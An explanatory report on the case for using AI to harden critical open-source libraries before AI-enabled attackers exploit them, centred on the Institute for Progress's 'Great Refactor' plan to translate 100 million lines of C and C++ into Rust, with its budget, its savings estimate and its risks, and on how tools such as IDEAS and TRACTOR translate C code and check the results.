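# Using AI to harden critical open-source code before AI-enabled attackers exploit it

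## What hardening code means and why the proposals set a deadline

Hardening software means changing it so that it has fewer flaws an attacker can exploit. The software here is open source, so anyone can read the code, copy it and build it into their own programs. Most programs use a lot of open-source code. A developer who needs to decompress a file or set up an encrypted connection will nearly always use an existing library, a package of ready-made code for that job, and the library will in turn use others. Each of these libraries is a dependency of the finished program, so a company that chose only a few can have hundreds.

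An open-source project's maintainers, the people who review and accept changes to it, are often few and unpaid. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) points out that PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time. Log4j, a Java library that records what a program does, had a handful of volunteer maintainers when a severe flaw in it came to light in 2021. Attackers used the flaw to get into systems around the world, including US state government networks, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) to rewrite important libraries with AI. Code like PHP and Log4j is called critical because many essential systems depend on it, so one flaw in it exposes them all.

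### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its owner doesn't want. An exploit is a working method for doing this, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Someone who notices that a program could corrupt its own memory still has to work out which input would let them use the corruption to take control, and many flaws never lead to a working exploit. Publicly known flaws are listed in a shared catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are called CVEs.

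Two lines of C, the language of much older infrastructure code, are enough to show the most notorious kind of mistake:

```c
int readings[4];
readings[i] = value;
```

The first line reserves memory for four numbers, at positions 0 to 3. The second stores a number at position `i`. Suppose `i` comes from a network message and the sender has set it to 7. A C compiler normally adds no check that `i` is in range, so the program writes to where position 7 would be, overwriting whatever was stored there. This is called an out-of-bounds write. The damage is sometimes harmless, but if the overwritten memory determines which instructions the program runs next, a sender who chooses both the position and the number stored there may be able to take over the program.

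The same two lines in Rust look almost identical but behave differently. If the position is a fixed number that is plainly too large, the compiler rejects the program. Usually the position is known only while the program is running, so the compiler inserts a check before the write, and the program halts if the check fails. An attacker who can repeatedly halt a server is still a problem, but the memory stays intact. Rust prevents other memory errors before the program runs. The compiler enforces rules about which part of a program owns a piece of memory, and these stop a programmer from using memory that the program has already given back. IFP describes Rust's memory rules in general as working at that stage, which is right for ownership but wrong for most array positions. Programmers can also exempt parts of a program from some of the checks. In those parts, known as unsafe Rust, safety again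 depends on the programmer's care.

Memory-safety flaws are bugs that let a program read or write memory it should not. The standard reason for tackling them first is that they make up about 70% of the serious flaws in C and C++ code. In 2019 Matt Miller of Microsoft reported that they were about 70% of the flaws Microsoft fixed in security updates each year, and in 2020 Google's Chrome team found roughly the same share among the browser's high-severity security bugs. The figure is well founded for big C and C++ products, but neither count covers small volunteer-run libraries, and for any particular library it is a guess. The claim has also become broader as it has been repeated. IFP applies the 70% to all vulnerabilities in C and C++ code in its main text and, in a footnote, to critical CVEs generally, which is a much larger claim.

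### Three routes to hardened code

The oldest way to harden code is find-and-patch, which means searching existing code for flaws and fixing them one at a time. Fuzzing automates part of the search by running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to provoke failures, and AI models can now also read source code much as a human reviewer would. Find-and-patch works on any kind of flaw in any language. A patch changes little beyond the flaw it fixes, so users can usually install the new version without changing their own code. But each patch removes only one flaw, and nobody knows how many are left.

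Rewriting the program in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes most memory-safety flaws at once, including those that nobody has found. Other mistakes can remain. Log4j, for example, is written in Java, which is also memory-safe, and its 2021 flaw lay in what the library did with the text it received. A rewrite can also introduce new errors, because the new program has to reproduce behavior that users rely on but that nobody may have written down. IFP expects attackers to turn to other weaknesses as memory-safety flaws become scarce, including social engineering (tricking people).

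In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. The proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. However, the proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits. A decompression program proven never to write out of bounds could still return the wrong file if nobody specified what the right file is. The proof also normally assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

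A project can combine these approaches. IFP sees a Rust version of a library as a convenient starting point for later proofs. A shortage of skilled labor has held all of them back. Converting even a moderately sized C codebase to Rust used to take several person-years, by IFP's estimate, and few engineers know Rust well. AI reduces the labor needed to harden code, which is why ambitious proposals have become thinkable, but it also reduces the labor needed to attack it.

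### The race argument

Proposals to harden code with AI tend to come with a date attached. The reasoning behind the date runs roughly like this:

1. AI lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, for attackers and defenders alike.
2. An attacker needs one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with every flaw an attacker might find.
3. A fix protects nobody until it reaches deployment, the stage at which it runs on the systems that need it. Publishing the fix meanwhile helps attackers see where the flaw was.
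4. So removing a flaw before attackers can search cheaply is worth more than removing the same flaw afterwards.

Few people dispute that AI will help attackers find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In an earlier forecast of threats up to 2027, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), identified AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development as the most significant change to come.

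There are figures for the third step. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Dream who watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aim it at government customers. The median company took 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Comparing one fast attacker with a typical company overstates the usual gap, but 43 days is more than a hundred times nine hours, so a less skilled attacker would still have plenty of time.

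The second step rests on an unstated assumption about how many flaws there are. Suppose a library has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and an attacker's search has a 1% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or almost 100%. If defenders patch half the flaws, it is still above 99%. With 100 flaws left it is 63%, and with ten left about 10%. Under these assumptions, early patching reduces the risk very little until few flaws remain, and a rewrite that removes a whole class of flaws at once looks much better. But the assumption of independence is doubtful. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will probably find similar flaws first, so a defender who searches early removes the flaws an attacker was about to find. The value of find-and-patch therefore depends largely on how much the two sides' searches overlap.

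### The case that defenders gain more

Some people think AI favors the defense. Developers can search their own code before they release it, so many flaws never reach a user. Once they fix a flaw, exploits that depend on it no longer work against anyone who installs the update. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that many defenders can also look for flaws in parallel. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech that one such defender, the Linux kernel project, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this fall (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, November 3, 2026).

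Maintainers see new code before attackers do, but this advantage is weaker for the old open-source libraries that matter here. These have been public for years, and an attacker can run a model over them on the same day as the maintainer. The better argument is that a fix is permanent, though this depends on people installing the update.

Both sides could be right, since AI may help attackers more at first and defenders more later. The experts whom Axios consulted expect AI in the long run to repair flaws before attackers reach them and to write code without security flaws. They also expect a gap of two to three years between attackers automating and defenders seeing the benefit. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, likewise thinks AI will probably help attackers more in the short term,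 because autonomous systems for defending networks are not yet mature enough to rely on. That reason applies less to repairing a library than to guarding a live network, because a maintainer can take a week to check a change with no harm beyond the delay. If such a gap exists, a deadline makes sense as a way to get the repairs done before it opens, or at least before it grows wide.

### How much of the deadline has passed

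On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity work at the time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes how the company limited access to a few major technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing. This was an attempt to give defenders a head start, but the head start was short, because nine weeks later Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

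Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing brought a surge in recorded vulnerabilities, but it also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Anyone who had planned around the old trend therefore had roughly half a year less to prepare for AI-built exploits, and lost an unknown amount of time to prepare for AI-discovered flaws.

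Models have become more capable since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether they can break into simulated company networks without human help. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these networks in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately built in a way to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

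Evidence about real attackers is more mixed. On November 24 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said that such campaigns had begun by October and had hit several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. (An executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. So attackers do have the tools, but at least in the British cases they have mostly used them to exploit old weaknesses faster. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses was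 new and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Hardening a compression library would not have stopped an agent that found a forgotten password key, because the agent would not have needed a new flaw in the library.

The number of known flaws has reached a record. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws, and says the share that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. The share was similarly low among AI-discovered flaws, at about 1%, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. In July, a VulnCheck researcher took this as a sign that AI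 was so far helping research more than exploitation.

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same, doubling the total would double the number exploited, from about 700 to about 1,400. That fits Google's finding that exploitations had grown by almost 100%, which *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October. It fits less well with Martin's report a month later that experts had yet to see exploitation rise in line with discovery. The sources may be counting different things, since one exploited flaw can affect a single victim or thousands.

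The remaining part of the deadline concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI reports that they trail the best models by four to six months. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects that during 2027 they will reach a capability comparable to that shown in the December test. In August 2025, IFP set its target for 2030.

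## The Great Refactor: a plan to rewrite 100 million lines in Rust

*The Great Refactor*, written by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for IFP, proposes a new non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source C and C++ into Rust by 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. The scale is unusual. By comparison, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is funding a three-year doctoral project on the same problem that aims to translate hundreds of thousands of lines (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*).

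Refactoring usually means reorganizing code without changing what it does, and the plan includes some of that as well as translation. Older tools converted C into Rust as literally as they could. IFP thinks AI could also improve a library's structure as it translates, which would make the new version easier to maintain but harder to compare with the old one piece by piece.

IFP doesn't expect the market to do this work. Companies have good reason to secure their own code, but when thousands of them share a library, each can leave its upkeep to the others.

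### Why a focused research organization

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit with one technical goal and a planned end date. A chief executive and a full-time team run it much like a startup, but it doesn't need a product to sell. IFP cites two successes: FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, and the Lean FRO, which develops the proof checker Lean. More than 30 philanthropic organizations and several government bodies have funded FROs, according to an interview with the model's proponents from FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. *NSF Wants To Supercharge FROs* reports about ten teams so far. It also describes a pilot program in which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) will give independent research organizations up to $1 billion.

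IFP also considered a new team inside government, a federally funded research center within a non-profit, and another project at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It preferred an FRO because an FRO can take private money, change direction quickly as AI models improve, and use its independence to help attract top engineers. DARPA's TRACTOR program already funds research into new translation methods. IFP wants the FRO to apply whatever tools exist and spend little on inventing better ones, since it expects general-purpose models to get better at translation anyway.

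That bet has proved correct so far. According to daily.dev's summary of a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article on the plan, AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with oversight. By the end of October, Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) had reported that AI agents moved Bun, a JavaScript toolkit of 535,000 lines, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

The model's end date is a weakness for this job. A dataset or scientific instrument can outlast the team that built it with little further work, but a library needs someone to fix and update it for as long as people use it.

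### Choosing the libraries and checking the translations

The FRO would rank libraries by how widely used and well maintained they are, how much they matter for security, and how hard they would be to translate. IFP doesn't say how to weigh these criteria. Its ideal candidate is a library that widely used software depends on, that has few maintainers, and that has enough tests to show whether a translation works. IFP suggests starting with libraries that parse files, implement network protocols or provide basic system functions, where many of the worst flaws have occurred.

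IFP's sample cases include OpenSSL, an encryption library that had five core developers in 2014, when the Heartbleed flaw exposed data on at least half a million servers. Another is Dnsmasq, which handles network addresses in many home routers and had one primary maintainer when several memory-safety flaws came to light in 2017. The mail server Exim, also among the cases, is a poor fit. The flaw IFP cites, CVE-2019-10149, let a sender run commands through text that Exim had failed to check. IFP lists it as a memory overflow, but it wasn't one, and Rust's memory rules wouldn't have prevented it. They would have helped with some later Exim flaws.

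The selection criteria conflict, because a library that lacks maintainers will often lack good tests too. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) describes two AI-made Rust versions of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Both appeared this fall, one at a claimed cost of $8,600. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, attributes this to curl's thorough documentation, its thousands of test cases and the years of curl code in the models' training data. A neglected library has much less of all three, so the FRO would often have to write tests before it could trust a translation.

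IFP wants a "validation engine" that automatically assesses whether each translated library behaves like the original. The engine should go beyond fuzzing and unit tests (small tests of individual functions), and Rust and security experts would then review the results. IFP sets out what the engine should achieve and leaves its design to the FRO. It thinks such an engine is possible because of the discriminator-generator gap, the difference between how well a model writes something and how well it judges it. If models judge code better than they write it, a second pass will catch some errors from the first. It may miss others, since a model that misreads the C code when translating may misread it the same way when checking.

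Google has since tried something similar on giflib, a library that reads GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the rewrite as a way to deal with memory-safety flaws. As part of the method, Google ran the old and new versions on the same generated inputs. The Rust version ran as fast as the original, but AI translation needed continuing human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). This is encouraging for parsing libraries, which take a file and produce a result that is easy to compare. It is weaker evidence for software such as a Bluetooth system, whose behavior depends on timing and other devices.

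### The budget and the reviewers

IFP puts the cost at $19.63 million a year, or $98.15 million over five years.

| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| 15 Rust engineers to validate translations | 3.00 |
| 5 AI engineers | 2.13 |
| 5 security engineers | 1.10 |
| 5 infrastructure engineers | 1.10 |
| 5 developer-relations staff to help with adoption | 1.00 |
| 5 executives and administrators | 1.00 |
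| 3 formal verification experts | 0.66 |
| Benefits and taxes, at 40% of pay | 3.99 |
| AI services | 1.00 |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | 2.00 |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | 1.00 |
| Rent, insurance, legal and other overheads | 1.65 |
| **Total** | **19.63** |

The 43 staff account for about 71% of the money and AI services for only 5%. That is five cents per line of code, which now looks low. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub used agents to port the software behind its coding assistant to 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents per line. At that rate, the FRO would need $15 million for AI over five years instead of $5 million, though it could probably find the extra $10 million.

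The shortage of reviewers is a bigger problem. IFP says that human review has replaced translation as the main bottleneck. If 15 engineers validate 100 million lines in five years, each must cover 1.33 million lines a year. With 250 working days a year, that is about 5,300 lines a day, or 11 lines a minute for eight hours. Nobody can check unfamiliar code for subtle security errors at that speed. Adding the security engineers and verification experts only reduces the load to about 3,500 lines a day.

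If a reviewer could carefully check 500 lines a day, the 15 engineers would get through about 9% of the code in five years. Reviewing all of it in that time would take 160 engineers and cost $224 million at IFP's salaries, more than twice the whole budget. So the plan works only if the validation engine is reliable enough for people to skip more than 90% of the lines. The engineers could sensibly concentrate on unsafe Rust and code that handles untrusted input, but this would make the engine the main safeguard and expert review a spot check, whereas IFP describes review as the final layer.

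Adoption would also stretch the staff. If the average library had 100,000 lines, the target would cover 1,000 libraries, and each of the five developer-relations staff would be responsible for 200 of them. The $10 million in grants would come to $10,000 per library over five years. IFP plans to give grants to only some of the projects, which would help those maintainers more but leave the others without grants.

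In its summary, IFP says the US government should fund the effort with $100 million, but its detailed recommendations put the government's share at $50–75 million over five years. The money would come from DARPA, the NSF or a new interagency program, perhaps in stages as the FRO secured code that government software depends on. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon would cover 30–40% of the total and lend their expertise. In return they would get early access to the new libraries, which is an odd reward for work on open-source code because everyone else would be running the old versions in the meantime.

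### Where the $2 billion saving comes from

IFP estimates that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It gives four inputs: an exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average, a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and 70% of flaws concern memory safety. The total also depends on how many flaws IFP assumed the code contains. IFP doesn't give that number, but it can be calculated from the $2 billion and the other inputs.

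On one reading, removing a memory-safety flaw saves the expected cost of an incident plus the cost of a fix that nobody now has to make:

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

Only 70% of flaws are of this kind, so the average saving per flaw is 0.7 × $27,000, or $18,900. Dividing $2 billion by $18,900 gives about 106,000 flaws, or roughly one per thousand lines. (If IFP subtracted the $3,000 instead of adding it, the answer would be about 1.4 per thousand.)

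That would be about as many flaws as VulnCheck counted in all the world's software between January and mid-November of 2026. IFP offers no evidence for the number, though it could be right, since most flaws in old code may still be undiscovered and the FRO would pick libraries with a bad record. The saving is proportional to the number of flaws. With one flaw per 10,000 lines, it would be about $190 million, still nearly twice the cost. The project would break even at about one flaw per 19,000 lines.

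The exploited share matters almost as much. At one flaw per thousand lines, replacing 0.5% with VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% raises the saving to about $4.9 billion, and a share of 0.1% lowers it to about $550 million. But combining a high flaw count with a high exploited share would be a mistake, because VulnCheck's percentage applies to flaws that have been found and published, while a count of one per thousand lines presumably includes many that nobody has found. If only a tenth of the flaws would ever have become known, and the 0.5% applies to that tenth, the saving drops back to about $190 million.

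The other inputs are uncertain too. The 70% share comes from large products, and if it were half that in small libraries, the saving would halve. The cost of an incident also varies enormously. IFP estimates that cleaning up after Heartbleed cost at least $500 million, as much as a hundred average incidents. Preventing one more flaw like that would save five times what the FRO would cost, while removing thousands of obscure flaws might save very little. The estimate also assumes that users switch to the Rust versions and that the rewrites introduce no costly flaws of their own.

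So the $2 billion is best read as an illustration. Spending $100 million would still be justified if the inputs were fairly far off, but not if the new libraries weren't adopted.

### The risks IFP concedes

IFP lists four risks in an appendix, and its answers vary in strength.

| Risk | IFP's answer |
|---|---|
| Attackers will turn to other weaknesses, including social engineering | It expects this and considers other weaknesses beyond the project's scope |
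| AI may write insecure code, and even extensive tests may not show that a translation matches the original | Models can help check each other's output; the FRO would add strict testing, expert oversight and validation in small steps |
| Organizations may not install the new versions | Incentives for prompt updating could help, but the plan doesn't solve this directly |
| Maintainers may not know Rust well enough to take over | The FRO would involve them early and give them migration support and AI tools; resistance should fade as Rust spreads |

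Ubuntu, which has been replacing basic command-line tools with Rust versions, offers some evidence on the first risk. These tools drew 44 security advisories, and Botmonster Tech reports that none concerned a memory bug, so Rust evidently prevented the errors it was chosen to prevent. But 44 advisories is a lot for programs that mostly copy, move and delete files, and a new program can have logic errors that its predecessor's developers fixed years ago. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, is open to Rust but also says it won't fix logic errors. IFP's savings estimate doesn't account for the logic errors a rewrite can introduce.

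IFP's answer to the fourth risk treats maintainers' reluctance mainly as a matter of skill and habit, but some maintainers object to AI itself. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, has banned AI contributions to the project. InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026) reports that he did so because he thinks automated submissions lower code quality and weaken relationships between contributors. More AI tools won't win over a maintainer who thinks this. Zig is only one project, and the FRO could publish a Rust version without the original maintainers' consent, but that version would need its own maintainers.

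### Objections to rewriting in Rust

Few languages are as well suited as Rust to replacing C libraries inside existing software. Most memory-safe languages rely on a garbage collector, a component that runs alongside the program and reclaims memory it no longer needs. Rust doesn't, so a C program can call a Rust library much as it would call a C library. This is a better argument for Rust than IFP's incorrect claim that it is the world's most used memory-safe language. Java, Python and JavaScript are all memory-safe and far more widely used.

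The more serious objections are to rewriting old code at all. IFP cites Android, where the share of vulnerabilities that concern memory safety fell from 76% to 24% in six years. But Google's Android team achieved this mainly by writing *new* code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. The team reasoned that code gets safer with age, as people find and fix its flaws. If that holds for the libraries IFP has in mind, rewriting them is a costly way to remove flaws that are already becoming rare, and it risks introducing new ones. But code gets safer only if somebody is looking at it, and this year's AI searches have turned up many flaws that people had missed for years. The Android result supports using Rust, but it is little help in deciding whether to rewrite a neglected library.

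Another option is to keep the C code and limit the damage its flaws can do. Compilers can add some of the missing range checks to existing code, and a program can run a risky library in isolation, so that an attacker who takes over the library gets no further. Both are much less work than a rewrite. However, the checks either catch fewer kinds of error than Rust does or slow the program down, and isolation doesn't fix the underlying flaw.

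The translated code may also be hard to maintain. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* warns that automated translation tends to produce working programs that keep the structure of C++ and so miss many of Rust's benefits. *Great Refactor Initiative*, by alexmorgan, reports similar worries from experts in an IEEE Spectrum article. Dan Wallach of DARPA asks whether translated code looks like what a skilled Rust programmer would have written from scratch. Triplett, another of the experts, expects AI-translated code to be harder to maintain than a manual translation. IFP wants the new libraries to be "a delight to maintain," but a reviewer with 5,300 lines to cover each day would have no time to improve them.

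Stenberg goes further and argues that writing the code once was never the hard part. In his view, curl is the product of many decisions and years of feedback from users. A rewrite can copy the decisions visible in the code or the tests, but it doesn't come with people who know why they were made. Stenberg is obviously attached to the original, but his argument applies closely to the FRO because its staff would leave after five years. IFP proposes to judge the project partly by adoption rates and the long-term health of the new libraries, but most of that evidence would arrive after the money had run out.

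### Whether the project has started

The full project doesn't appear to have begun. In January 2026, IFP announced that Bradley had secured grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders "to explore founding a nonprofit" that would eliminate memory-safety flaws in open-source code and critical infrastructure. IFP gave no amount, but a grant to explore founding an organization falls far short of the project's $98 million budget. According to daily.dev's summary, the IEEE Spectrum article still lists raising the $100 million among the main challenges. In September, *The Launch Sequence*, the IFP collection that includes the plan, presented it as a proposal and mentioned no launch.

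The NSF's pilot program might be a natural source of public money, since it supports independent research organizations and IFP had named the agency as a possible funder. Neither IFP nor the NSF has announced such a grant. Existing philanthropy for memory-safe software is on a much smaller scale. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit that develops memory-safe replacements for important internet software, received $100,000 from Craig Newmark Philanthropies for 2026, about 0.5% of the FRO's planned annual budget. ISRG has other funders and has gotten results by concentrating on a few programs. ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) reports that its version of sudo, the command that gives a user administrator rights, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025.

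The delay has made the target harder to reach. An FRO that opened in January 2027 would have three years left before 2030, and 15 reviewers would each have to cover about 8,900 lines a day. Keeping to the original 5,300 lines each would take 25 reviewers. But translations have become much easier to produce. Bradley told IEEE Spectrum that in five years anyone who wanted a Rust version of a major library would be able to make one, and for curl this became possible in less than a year. If Bradley's non-profit opens, it could reasonably spend less effort on producing translations and more on checking them and finding maintainers.

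## How AI translates C into Rust, and how the result is checked

Translating C into Rust is hard because a Rust program has to state things that a C program leaves out. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, a blog post by a programming-languages researcher, shows this with a function that swaps two numbers:

```c
void swap(int *a, int *b) {
    int tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

The parameters `a` and `b` are pointers, which hold the memory addresses of two numbers rather than the numbers themselves. A compiler can't determine from the code whether those addresses are valid, which part of the program owns the memory there, or whether both pointers hold the same address.

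A rule-based translator converts code by fixed rules, without a language model. The best known, c2rust, produces roughly this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn swap(a: *mut c_int, b: *mut c_int) {
    let tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

Here `*mut` marks a raw pointer, which works as it does in C. Rust lets a program follow raw pointers only in unsafe code, so the translation does the right thing but is no safer than the original. A safe version uses references instead:

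```rust
pub fn swap(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32) {
    let tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

The body is the same, but `&mut` now requires every caller to pass references that point to live numbers, and no other reference in use may point to the same number. `swap(&x, &x)` is legal in C and does nothing, but the equivalent call in Rust doesn't compile. Neither does a call that swaps the array elements at positions `i` and `j`, because the compiler can't rule out that `i` equals `j`. A Rust programmer would use the array's built-in swap method instead.

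So a translator can't produce the safe version from the function alone. It also needs the code in the rest of the program that calls the function, and it may have to rewrite that code too. Many callers of a shared library are in other people's programs, which the translator can't access.

### What counts as a correct translation

The same blog post calls the problem ill-formed because a C program permits more than its programmer intended. In C, for example, other code could use a loop counter's memory address to change the counter in the middle of the loop, which an ordinary Rust loop doesn't allow. Preserving every such possibility makes the translation unsafe, so a safe translation has to drop some of them and relies on a guess about which ones mattered. Rust also lacks a complete formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program does, so nobody can fully prove that the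 guess was right.

This is a good objection to anyone who promises a proof, but it matters less for testing, since anyone can run two programs on the same file and compare the results. For hardening, a good translation matches the C version wherever that version works properly and differs where it would corrupt memory, such as when a malicious input makes it write outside its memory. Somebody has to decide whether each difference is a fix or a mistake. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software with formal methods, rewrote some of the Linux kernel's parsing code in Rust and documented every place where the new version departs from the C, so that a reviewer can check each one.

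### From C to Rust, step by step

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's translation tool, IDEAS. The tool first splits the program into functions, data structures and global variables, then translates them one at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing else. If several pieces refer to one another in a circle, it translates them together. Ordinary software splits the program and selects the input for the language model, which can't run anything or decide what to translate next.

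For each piece, the model gets the C code, the relevant Rust written so far, and examples of how the rest of the C program uses the piece. The examples supply some of the information missing from the piece itself. In one data structure, the C code declared a field called `hash_table` as a pointer to any type, and only a function elsewhere showed that it pointed to a particular kind of index. When the model was given that function, it gave the field the right type in ten out of ten attempts.

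The compiler then checks the model's Rust. A line at the top of each file forbids unsafe code, so the model can't fall back on raw pointers. If the piece doesn't compile, IDEAS has the model try again, up to a set number of attempts.

Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so the next step is to run the project's existing tests, which are usually written for a C program. IDEAS gives each translated piece a thin wrapper that other code can call like the original C function, then swaps it into the C program so the tests can run on the mix of C and Rust. If a test fails, the model translates the newest piece again from scratch. Sometimes the fault is in a data structure that the model translated much earlier, which takes a lot of work to fix because so much later code depends on it. IDEAS tries to catch these faults early by converting sample data from C to Rust and back and checking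 that nothing has changed.

Old tests cover only the cases somebody thought to test. Differential testing can cover more because it runs the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compares the results, so nobody has to write down the right answers. Combined with fuzzing, it can test hundreds of millions of inputs. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses a symbolic form of differential testing, which treats inputs as unknown quantities so that one comparison can cover many possible inputs.

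These comparisons can miss flaws if the test setup keeps them from appearing. In the kernel code that Runtime Verification rewrote, one pass over the data calculated how much memory to reserve, and a second pass could write more than that. If the testers had given the parser plenty of memory instead of the calculated amount, the flaw could not have appeared in either version.

Projects differ on when to remove unsafe code. Intel forbids it from the start. In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation*, Henriksson had AI agents first translate C literally into Rust that still handled memory as C does, then make it safe. For jpegxr, an image library of 31,000 lines, the literal copy took 10 hours including tests, and the cleanup took nearly nine more. A literal copy is easier to compare with the original, but the cleanup can introduce more errors, and a busy project may never do it.

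Some unsafe code usually remains, and the wrappers often need it. Arvinte and Cornelius regard the wrappers as temporary, to be discarded once the whole program is in Rust. That works for a self-contained program, but a library that thousands of C programs use has to keep its wrappers because those programs call the library through them. The hardened library would then have a core of safe Rust, with unsafe code in the wrappers around it. People review the result last, and they would do well to start with the wrappers.

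### TRACTOR's teams and their results

DARPA wants the teams in its TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) to automate the translation and produce the safe Rust that a skilled developer would have written. The teams combine language models with older, more predictable methods in different proportions.

Galois, a company known for formal methods, works with Immunant (which develops c2rust), the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a translator, CRISP, that rewrites C in small steps and uses program analysis to guide and check what the AI proposes. A second tool, CLEAR, compares the C and Rust versions. Because Rust lacks a formal semantics of its own, CLEAR uses one for LLVM, an intermediate language into which compilers can turn both C and Rust. CLEAR is also meant for concurrent programs, which do several things at once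 and are especially hard to test. Galois presents it both as a testing tool that cross-checks execution traces and as a way to verify equivalence formally. Matching traces alone would not verify equivalence, because they are evidence only about the runs compared.

ForCLift, a project of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois, has a $5 million award. Barrett-Wilt, in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports that the team is building formal models of C and Rust so that its tools can certify translations that AI helped write. The team is targeting software for aircraft, cars and defense. The method has worked in narrower domains, but Berkeley's Alvin Cheung, who co-leads the project, calls extending it to C and Rust "a complex and unsolved problem."

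For the program's evaluation, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts together sets of small C projects. The second set has 80, each between 150 and 3,000 lines long, with features that make C dangerous, such as manual memory allocation and pointers to unspecified types. A project counts as a success only if its translation passes every test. Arvinte and Cornelius ran IDEAS on this set with two models, with and without test results as feedback during translation:

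| Model | Successes without feedback | Successes with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Newer models would probably do better. But these are short programs with tests that experts wrote for the purpose, and some projects have only a single test. Longer programs give a model more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a model translates a 3,000-line piece without errors 75 times out of 80, and errors in different pieces are independent. A program of 112,000 lines contains about 37 such pieces, so the chance that all of them are right is 0.9375<sup>37</sup>, or about 9%.

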